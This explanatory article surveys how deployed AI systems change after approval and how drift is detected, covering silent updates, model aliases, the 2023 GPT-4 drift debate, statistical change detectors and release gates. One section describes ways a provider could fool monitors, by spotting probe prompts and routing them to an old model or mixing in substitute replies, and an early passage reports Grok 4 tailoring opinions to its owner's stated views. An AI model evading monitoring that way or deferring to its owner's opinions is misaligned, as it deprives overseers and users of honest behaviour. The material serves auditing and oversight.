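# Drift detection and re-review after changes to AI systems

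## How a deployed AI system changes, and what counts as behavioural drift

Drift detection means checking whether an AI system still behaves as it did when it was last tested and approved. Re-review is a new decision, by people accountable for the result, on whether a changed system may stay in use. The two go together because the companies that run AI systems keep editing them after release, and any edit can change the behaviour that testers measured. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, chemical plants and builders have long faced a similar problem, and they have rules on which changes need fresh approval. For AI systems, both the methods for measuring drift and the rules for re-review are still new.

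In mid-July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok 4. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the line in xAI's published prompt changes and quoted the company's explanation that when users asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 had been searching for what xAI or Musk had said and matching its answer to that.

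Suppose a newspaper had tested Grok 4 on political questions and cleared it for its staff a week before one line was added to the system. Would the clearance still hold?

Earlier prompt edits that month had large effects. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok before and after such edits. By 11 July, according to the news site The Decoder, the answers had moved further to the right on more than half of the questions, though they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The newspaper can't infer from this what the later line did, but the earlier edits show that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

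### The layers that can change

A deployed system's configuration is everything that shapes its output. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort configuration changes into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (components such as prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing) and a surface layer (differences such as those between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model). They observe that governance frameworks mostly apply to the model layer, while many changes happen in the other two layers.

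Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, distinguish pre-training, which gives a model its capabilities and takes months, from fine-tuning, which is cheap, shapes how the model answers, and happens regularly. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, both in ChatGPT and in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Weights can also change without training. Quantization stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory, and hosts quantize differently. Abraham and Bucknall found the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, running at a disclosed 4-bit precision on one hosting service and an undisclosed precision on another.

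The system prompt is even easier to edit. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps and revises it periodically. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that these revisions do not apply to the API, so a customer who ran tests through the API has tested a system with different instructions from the one its staff use in a browser. Willison reported in 2026 that the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had recently shrunk by 80%. Even a tiny edit can do harm, as Anthropic found in April 2026 with one instruction about length.

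Retrieval, the step that fetches documents or web pages for the model to read before it answers, can return different results even when nobody has edited the system. For example, Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. According to xAI, its searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

Tools are functions that a model can call, such as a code runner or a payments system. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that since 30 October 2026 developers have been able to replace the whole tool list during an agent session, with some tools changing on the next model call. A developer could give an agent a write tool halfway through a job that began with read-only access.

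Routing software decides which model, or which copy of it, handles a request. Since 9 July 2026, OpenAI has routed requests for "gpt-5.6" to gpt-5.6-sol, one of three sibling models. Changing that route would give the same customers a different model. Routing can also go wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's post-mortem of incidents in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

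Reasoning effort sets how long a model works on a problem before it replies. Anyone who doesn't choose a value gets the supplier's default, which the supplier can change. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the default at medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change in the default from high to medium on 4 March 2026, which the company reversed on 7 April.

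Serving software turns a request into input for the model and the model's output into a reply. On 3 February 2026, according to an earlier copy of OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made two models run about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. On 13 March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 took in images and told customers they did not need to do anything. On 25 September it fixed an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The second bug was evidently worse, but in both cases OpenAI decided whether the change mattered without knowing what any particular customer had approved.

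### Snapshots and aliases

Requesting the same model name every time keeps the model fixed only if the name refers to a snapshot, which is a single fixed version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name whose underlying version can change. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest on 5 May 2026 and pointed it at a new snapshot on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI also changed the alias's description, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers by August. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in continuous service while the model behind it changed. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months.

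The format of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer dateless names point to the latest version. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to.

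Providers offer snapshots because new versions are not better at everything. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant quotes the company's explanation from 2023: most metrics had improved in a new release, but some tasks might get worse, so customers could pin the old version. (To pin is to request a snapshot by name.)

Pinning a model version has two limits. First, it fixes only the weights. Anthropic promises constant weights for the life of a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. Second, pinning works only until the provider shuts the model down, after which the customer has to adopt a new one. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave users of three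 older image-model names until 1 December to switch, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

A customer who pins a model version at least knows when that version changes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change to a system or its behaviour that no public notice ties to a named version and a date. An unannounced edit to a safety classifier would be a silent update even if the model's weights stayed the same. The September image repair was not one, because a public notice tied it to a named version and a date.

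### A definition of drift

Reviewers compare a system with its reviewed baseline, which is the exact configuration that the last full review approved, together with its test results. Behavioural drift is a lasting difference between how a system behaves now and how it behaved at a stated baseline, beyond its normal random variation.

"Lasting" excludes outages and other brief problems. The definition requires a "stated baseline" because a system can change slightly every month and end up far from the version that reviewers saw, and someone who always compares it with last month's version will miss the drift. The change does not have to be bad or unintended to count. Chishti and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can violate an application's requirements. Their usage would exclude xAI's political edits to Grok, since xAI made them deliberately. The wider definition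 suits re-review better because the supplier's intentions make little difference to an organisation that approved the old behaviour.

Behavioural drift can be confused with data drift and concept drift. For example, clients of an accountancy firm might start asking its AI tax assistant about annual returns instead of payroll. This is data drift, in which the inputs change but the system may still answer any given question exactly as before. If the government then changes a tax rate, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. This is concept drift, in which the correct answer changes but the system does not. Asking a fixed set of questions again in the same words distinguishes both cases from behavioural drift, because the assistant's replies will not have changed, though the marking scheme will need an update after concept drift. However, if the assistant reads current web pages, a change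 in the world can alter its replies to the old questions, as the meme did with Grok. A lasting change of that kind is behavioural drift even though nobody touched the configuration.

Random variation is the difference between two runs of the same system. Language models usually choose each next word partly by chance, so an identical prompt can produce different replies. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their 25 prompts three to five times and found that replies to some prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. A tester who runs a prompt once before a change and once after it cannot tell drift from random variation. Running the baseline several times first shows how much its replies vary without any change.

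In the last case, the artefact changes but its behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's faster serving of February 2026 may be an example. The configuration changed, but if the replies differed from the old ones by no more than noise, there was no drift. OpenAI's assurance covered only the weights, so a customer who needed to know whether the replies had changed would have had to test them.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

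People still cite the best-known measurement of drift for things it did not find, although the models it tested are long obsolete. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including mathematics, medical exam questions, opinion surveys and code. They used the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low. They scored each task and recorded the length of replies and the mismatch, meaning how often the two versions of a model gave different final answers to the same prompt.

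To test code generation, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 recent problems rated "easy" on the practice site LeetCode, asked for the code only, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. In March, 52% of the replies ran and passed, but in June only 10% did. The drop occurred mainly because the June version wrapped its programs in triple quotation marks, probably so that they would display nicely in a chat window, and the judge could not run them. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June figure rose to 70% and the March figure stayed at 52%.

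The first version of the paper lacked that second calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it counted an attempt at helpfulness as a failure and never checked whether the code was correct. Their stronger objection was to the mathematics test, which asked whether a number is prime. GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, a drop reported in DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* and by other outlets. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so the drop reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of skill. They concluded that behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a decline in capability, meaning what a model can do if prompted in the right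 way.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to the test, and the drop in accuracy was smaller but still large, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always answering "prime" would have scored only 50%, so the March version was doing more than that. The two teams' choice of composites probably explains much of the gap between their results. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Roughly 95% of composites in that range have such a factor, which makes them easier to spot. Both teams also found that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step and replied with only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply therefore holds up well on code and fairly well on primes, and neither side disputes that the behaviour changed.

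Narayanan and Kapoor did not think this made the change harmless. Software built on the old behaviour breaks even if the model still has the capability. The revised paper also reports an improvement. An agent for answering questions from Wikipedia got 1.2% right with the March GPT-4 and 37.8% with the June one, partly because the March version kept failing to follow the reply format that the agent's software expected. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

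Measured against the definition of drift above, the study has a stated baseline, the March snapshot, but good evidence in only one place that a change exceeded random variation. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of survey questions, while two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. The visual puzzles might have shown the opposite case, in which a new version behaves almost the same as the old one, but the paper contradicts itself. According to the text, more than 90% of the replies were identical, while according to a figure caption, more than 60% changed.

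The study by Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so it did not catch a silent update. This contradicts Chishti and colleagues, who write that the fall from 52% to 10% came "without any version change". Customers using the alias gpt-4 would have seen the fall when OpenAI moved the alias, while customers pinned to the March snapshot would have seen no change. The misreading is understandable, since Chen and colleagues write of the "same" service changing and complain that it is unclear when and how updates happen. The misreading matters because comparing two labelled versions is much easier than noticing an unlabelled change.

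### Chance, false alarms and misses

Fifty coding problems is a small test, so a difference in results could be due to luck. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts it well below one in a thousand for the fall from 26 working programs out of 50 to 5. For the rise from 26 to 35 after the quotation marks were stripped, it is between roughly one in fifteen and one in ten, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. (Both versions faced the same problems, so a proper test would compare them problem by problem.) The study is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4's formatting changed, but rather weak evidence that its coding improved.

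A p-value is not the probability that the system is unchanged, and it does not measure how much a change matters. With enough prompts, even a trivial shift in comma placement will produce a very small p-value.

Anyone who turns such a test into a rule has to choose a cut-off, and the rule can then raise a false alarm when behaviour hasn't changed or miss a real change. With a cut-off of 0.05 and one test a day, a system that never changes will produce about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter cut-off reduces that number but misses more real changes for the same number of test prompts. Using more prompts, or running each one more times, makes it possible to reduce both kinds of error, but takes more money and time. Chishti and colleagues set their cut-offs by intuition and list how to set them properly as an open problem.

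### Three questions

The argument over GPT-4 mixed up questions that have different answers and call for different evidence:

1. Is it the same system?
2. Is it still good enough?
3. Does the earlier approval still apply?

Comparing records is the best way to tell whether a system has changed. The current snapshot, system prompt, tool list and settings are checked against those of the reviewed baseline. Outsiders often don't have these records. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers publishes enough for an outside party to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation. Without records, outsiders have to rely on a change detector, a statistical test of whether the system's outputs still come from the same distribution as before.

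Whether a model is good enough depends on how it is used. In June 2023, GPT-4 had become close to useless for a program that ran its code directly, but it was no worse, and perhaps better, for a programmer who read the code in a chat window. Engineers usually check for declines with a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they rerun after each change, but an average score over the suite can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The new version corrected some mistakes and introduced others, and a hospital would want to know which ones.

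The third question depends on what the approvers relied on, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two. An agent that gains a write tool may still pass every old test, even though people approved it because it could not alter anything. A change in tax law may make the tax assistant's approval out of date even if the assistant is identical to the reviewed baseline. Moving to faster servers, on the other hand, will often leave an approval valid.

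For the newspaper using Grok 4, the answer to the first question is no, because the instructions differ. The answer to the second is unknown until someone asks the model the political questions again, several times each. The answer to the third depends on whether the editors approved Grok 4 itself or Grok 4 with a particular set of instructions. If they never wrote that down, they will have to decide after the change has already reached their staff.

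## Detecting from outside that a served model has changed

A customer who can't see a provider's records can still send the model prompts and keep the replies. If the newspaper had saved a batch of Grok 4's replies on the day its editors cleared the model, and had sent the same prompts again a week later, it would have needed to know whether the two batches differed by more than random variation.

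Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The earlier replies are a sample from a probability distribution $P$, the later replies are a sample from $Q$, and the null hypothesis is that $P = Q$. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this framing to endpoints. An endpoint is a model as one provider serves it at one address. A tester can compare an endpoint with itself at an earlier date or with a trusted copy, such as the weights Meta publishes for its Llama models. A good test keeps false alarms at a chosen rate and has high power, the probability of detecting a real change.

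Changes to a served model are hard to detect from outside because so many replies are possible. Llama 3 picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 128,256, so two long replies to the same prompt almost never match exactly. A tester who counts identical replies therefore learns very little unless the sample is enormous.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao and colleagues' solution is to give credit for partial matches. Their measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies $y$ and $y'$ have the same token, up to a maximum length $L$:

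$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

For each prompt they then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the earlier batch, plus the average similarity within the later batch, minus twice the average similarity between the batches:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

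In an invented example that treats words as tokens, the earlier replies are "the river rose" and "the river fell", and the later ones are "a river rose" and "a river dried". Within each batch, two of the three words match. Between the batches, the four possible pairs have 2, 1, 1 and 1 matches, an average of 1.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. If both batches came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero.

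A permutation test turns this number into a p-value. The tester pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two new batches, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter when each reply was collected, so the original MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an MMD at least as large as the original.

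In their simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the Wikipedia prompts alone, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject a change will affect.

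"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of them served something different from Meta's weights. The outputs of one Perplexity endpoint differed from those of the real Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. The results are too old to show how these companies behave now. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so occasional checks are affordable, but hourly checks on many endpoints could be expensive.

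### Comparing log-probabilities

Text throws away most of what the model computed. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a much cheaper test on these log-probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly even when a model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different chips, so the test works with averages:

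1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Do this $N$ times in the earlier period and $N$ times in the later one.
2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log-probability in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token $i$, average its log-probability over the earlier responses, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and over the later ones, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
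4. Take the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Shuffle the $2N$ responses into two new groups $B$ times, compute $S^{(b)}$ for each shuffle, and find the p-value:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)}\ge S\}$$

The numbers in the following example are invented. A tester sends "x" four times in each period and gets log-probabilities for three tokens.

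| Token | Earlier responses | Mean | Later responses | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| "The" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.23, −1.19 | −1.20 | −1.10, −1.07, −1.09, −1.10 | −1.09 | 0.11 |
| "X" | −2.60, −2.64, −2.58, −2.58 | −2.60 | −2.41, −2.38, −2.42, −2.39 | −2.40 | 0.20 |

$S$ is (0.09 + 0.11 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.133. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. For every token, the earlier and later values do not overlap, so only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an $S$ as large as 0.133. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. A tester with a cut-off of 0.05 would conclude that the endpoint had changed, while one with a cut-off of 0.01 would need more samples. The probability of "It" has fallen from about 60% to 55%, a change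 too small to notice by reading four replies.

### How small a change the tests can find

Chauvin and colleagues created the TinyChange benchmark to compare detection methods. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, set a fraction of the weights to zero in others (pruning), and added random noise to the remaining variants. They ran each test 1,000 times comparing each original model with itself and 1,000 times comparing each variant with its original.

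The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a test on a changed model scores higher than a test on an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models, and the team used 100 algebra questions from it.

| Method | Overall AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
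| MMLU subset | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the exam overlap a lot, so the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but log-probability tracking clearly costs less, by a factor of over a thousand. It also did better on the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand pruned, whereas the exam needed one in sixteen and model equality testing needed half. The same team designed the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

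The yearly costs assume one sample of each prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test in the benchmark compared ten samples with ten others, so a customer sampling hourly would need about ten hours after a change to collect ten new samples.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training two small matrices whose product is added to them. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the weights of one small model. One step of full fine-tuning moved them $1.3\times10^{-5}$, and one step of LoRA moved them $4.3\times10^{-9}$, about 3,000 times less. Even 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one step of full fine-tuning.

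Their explanation is geometrical. A LoRA update can point in only a few independent directions (eight in this benchmark). If a full update has strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ along its independent directions, the best copy that uses only $k$ directions has size $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}$, which is smaller than the full update because it omits the remaining terms.

This probably explains only part of such a large gap. In standard LoRA, one of the two matrices starts at zero, so their product grows slowly at first. Chauvin and colleagues also used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, although developers usually set a higher one for LoRA. The LoRA changes that customers encounter may therefore be easier to detect than those in TinyChange.

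### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They did not rely on p-values here. A permutation test assumes that the order of the samples carries no information if nothing has changed, and an endpoint that is busier by day than by night can break that assumption. They compared each run of 24 samples with the next 24 and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. (They mention control charts, which add up small deviations over time, as a possible improvement.)

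This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The rule is strict, since an $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. It would miss the shift in the worked example above, and probably also the single fine-tuning steps that the method could detect in the laboratory, so the true number of changes may well be higher than 37.

It could also be lower, because the study had no ground truth. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

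Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. A majority was likely, though, because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. Based on each provider's totals, there were roughly 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year at the companies hosting open models and 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The 0.3 figure is based on only three changes, none of them among the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The difference is suggestive, and it is consistent with hosts choosing their own hardware, numerical precision and serving software for weights made by others.

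### Interfaces that return only text

Log-probability tracking works only where a provider supplies the log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 reachable endpoints (23%) supplied them. In 2026, several groups published tests that need only the model's text output.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the reply. At temperature zero, the least random setting, the model should always produce the most probable token, so most prompts give the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the weights. With a border input, tiny numerical fluctuations in the servers determine which of the two tokens is produced, so repeated requests return both. A slight change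 to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

The paper proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For a small change to the weights in direction $h$, at temperature $\tau$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma J\,h$$

where $J$ describes how the tokens' scores respond to changes in the weights and $\Sigma$ describes how spread out the output distribution is. If one token leads, $\Sigma$ shrinks faster than $\tau^2$ as the temperature falls, and the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens tie, $\Sigma$ does not vanish, and the ratio grows without limit for almost any direction of change.

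The tester first sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that return more than one answer. The tester then samples each kept prompt fifty more times as a reference. Later, the tester samples the prompts again and looks for tokens that have appeared or disappeared. If two tokens are tied, three new samples will all be the same token one time in four by chance, so checking a single prompt would raise far too many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore use five prompts and average the change in token frequencies.

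On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this detector reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The two comparisons used different sets of models and budgets, but this result suggests that model equality testing's earlier score of 0.670 was partly due to its settings.

The team found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how much they spent on the search. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched a public changelog entry for 29 January 2026, when the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The 2025 study had no such confirmation. However, a swap to another model is about the easiest change to detect. The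 method failed on two endpoints where the provider hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token.

Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses the same fixed set of prompts for every model. It takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending 800 requests for replies of a few tokens each, and converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt it computes the energy distance between the earlier embeddings $X$ and the later ones $Y$:

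$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further draws from the same batches. The logic is that of the MMD, with distances in place of similarities. The software adds up the distances over all prompts, gets a p-value from a permutation test, and combines the p-values from successive fingerprints using e-values, a measure of evidence that allows a tester to look after every new result without inflating the rate of false alarms.

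Leshin and colleagues tried five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper gives only one example of each kind of change and doesn't estimate how often the system misses changes or raises false alarms.

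Stability Monitor makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline after each change it detects. This logs each change separately but does not measure drift from the model that was reviewed. To measure that drift, an organisation should also keep the fingerprint from the date of its review and compare new ones with it.

Other text-only tests are for a customer who suspects a reseller of passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of what a model can recall, and uses the wrong answers it repeats consistently as well as the right ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers, colours and the like, because models differ in which items they pick most often. The test sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the answer counts with those from the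 official endpoint. It detected nearly all swaps across 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models with cost estimates, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

These tests react to different changes. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even minor overrides of the settings could trigger their test when the model itself had not changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit designed to ignore honest adjustments, and changing the temperature within its normal range barely affects the result. That suits a customer who fears fraud, but one who approved a particular configuration should choose a test that also reacts to changed settings. That customer should also send its probes through the whole deployed system, with the approved system prompt and tools in place, because probes sent straight to the provider's API would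 miss an edit to the customer's own instructions.

### Evasion, cause and harm

A provider could hide a change by detecting the probe and passing it to the old model. Detection would be easy because real users hardly ever send just the letter "x". *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this tactic and another, in which the provider randomly mixes replies from the correct model and a substitute to weaken the signal. Varied prompts that resemble ordinary traffic are harder to spot, but they cost more.

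Providers can also block probes without trying to hide anything. On 24 September 2025, within an hour, OpenAI began rejecting requests to its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens if they came through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted them. Chauvin and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI was targeting monitors, but the limit stopped one-token tests through OpenRouter.

Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine providers they examined have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competitive uses in language that could cover benchmarking.

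A test that finds no change does not prove that there was none. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers, acknowledges this limit in its own results, since the test covers only the prompts sent. A test on first tokens would also miss a provider that shortened long answers at busy times without changing how they begin.

A positive result is also limited because it does not identify the cause. When Stability Monitor flagged the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model's weights may not have changed. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of a Kimi K2 model at another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alert, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. DeepInfra might have been making constant changes or spreading requests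 over a mixture of machines that never gave consistent results. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish between the two.

A positive result also doesn't show that anything got worse. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on a coding test and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy, often because both endpoints were failing in different ways. One of the 2025 alerts, at the host Chutes, seems to have involved a superficial change in how the software labelled tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using cheap detectors to decide when to run more expensive investigations, which is the use the evidence best supports.

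### Linking a served model to its published evaluation

All these tests need a reference. The tester can use the published weights for an open-weight model, but the only reference for a closed model is output that the provider served. A comparison with last month's output cannot show that last month's model was the one described in the provider's safety report.

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard examines this link. It applies 29 questions, on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations, to nine companies that serve their own models. Four more questions apply to seven hosting services. One person scored everything using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently,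 so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

Based on the Scorecard, outsiders can't match a served model to its published evaluation at any of the nine companies, even though seven of them publish numerical safety results. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't link them to the snapshots offered in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

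Anthropic came closest to linking the model it serves to the one it evaluated. It names a fixed model ID, and its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions. Abraham and Bucknall still did not credit it with a complete link, because no public evidence proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the ID match those in the report.

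That standard is stricter than the paper's written definition, which requires only that an outsider can map a response to the right evaluation. Someone who trusted Anthropic's label could arguably do that for Opus 4.7. The zero is therefore a solid finding about verification but a more debatable one about labelling. A stronger link is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from its files, so an evaluator can check later that the files are identical.

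Some of the paper's minor figures are inconsistent. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the label beside the text says three. They also call Cohere the highest scorer, although OpenAI has more points, 23 to 22. Cohere leads only as a percentage (62.9% to 62.2%) because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The average of 44.4% assumes that all nine companies could earn 37 points, but two could earn only 35. Averaging the nine percentages gives 45.0%. None of this affects the main finding, and Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to every question on which all nine companies scored zero.

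A customer can avoid part of this problem by collecting reference samples during its own review, through the same route its staff will use. Later tests can then compare the system with the one the reviewers saw, whether or not the provider's published evaluation described that one. The newspaper could have collected such samples from Grok 4 for well under a dollar.

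## Testing a change before release

The owner of a system can test a change more easily than an outsider can detect one, because the owner knows what changed and can run the old and new versions side by side. The owner only needs to find out whether the new version is good enough to release, and doesn't have to prove that the system has changed.

Suppose the accountancy firm with the AI tax assistant wants to rewrite its system prompt. A typical test has five steps:

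1. Fix the baseline. Keep a copy of the reviewed baseline that still runs.
2. Assemble the regression suite and group its cases by the kind of harm a failure would do. Write down the limits for each group before running anything.
3. Run both configurations on the same cases, several times each, and grade all the replies in the same way.
4. Compare the two configurations within each group.
5. Release the change if every group is within its limits. Otherwise keep the old configuration.

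The last step is a release gate, a rule that blocks a change until it achieves stated test results.

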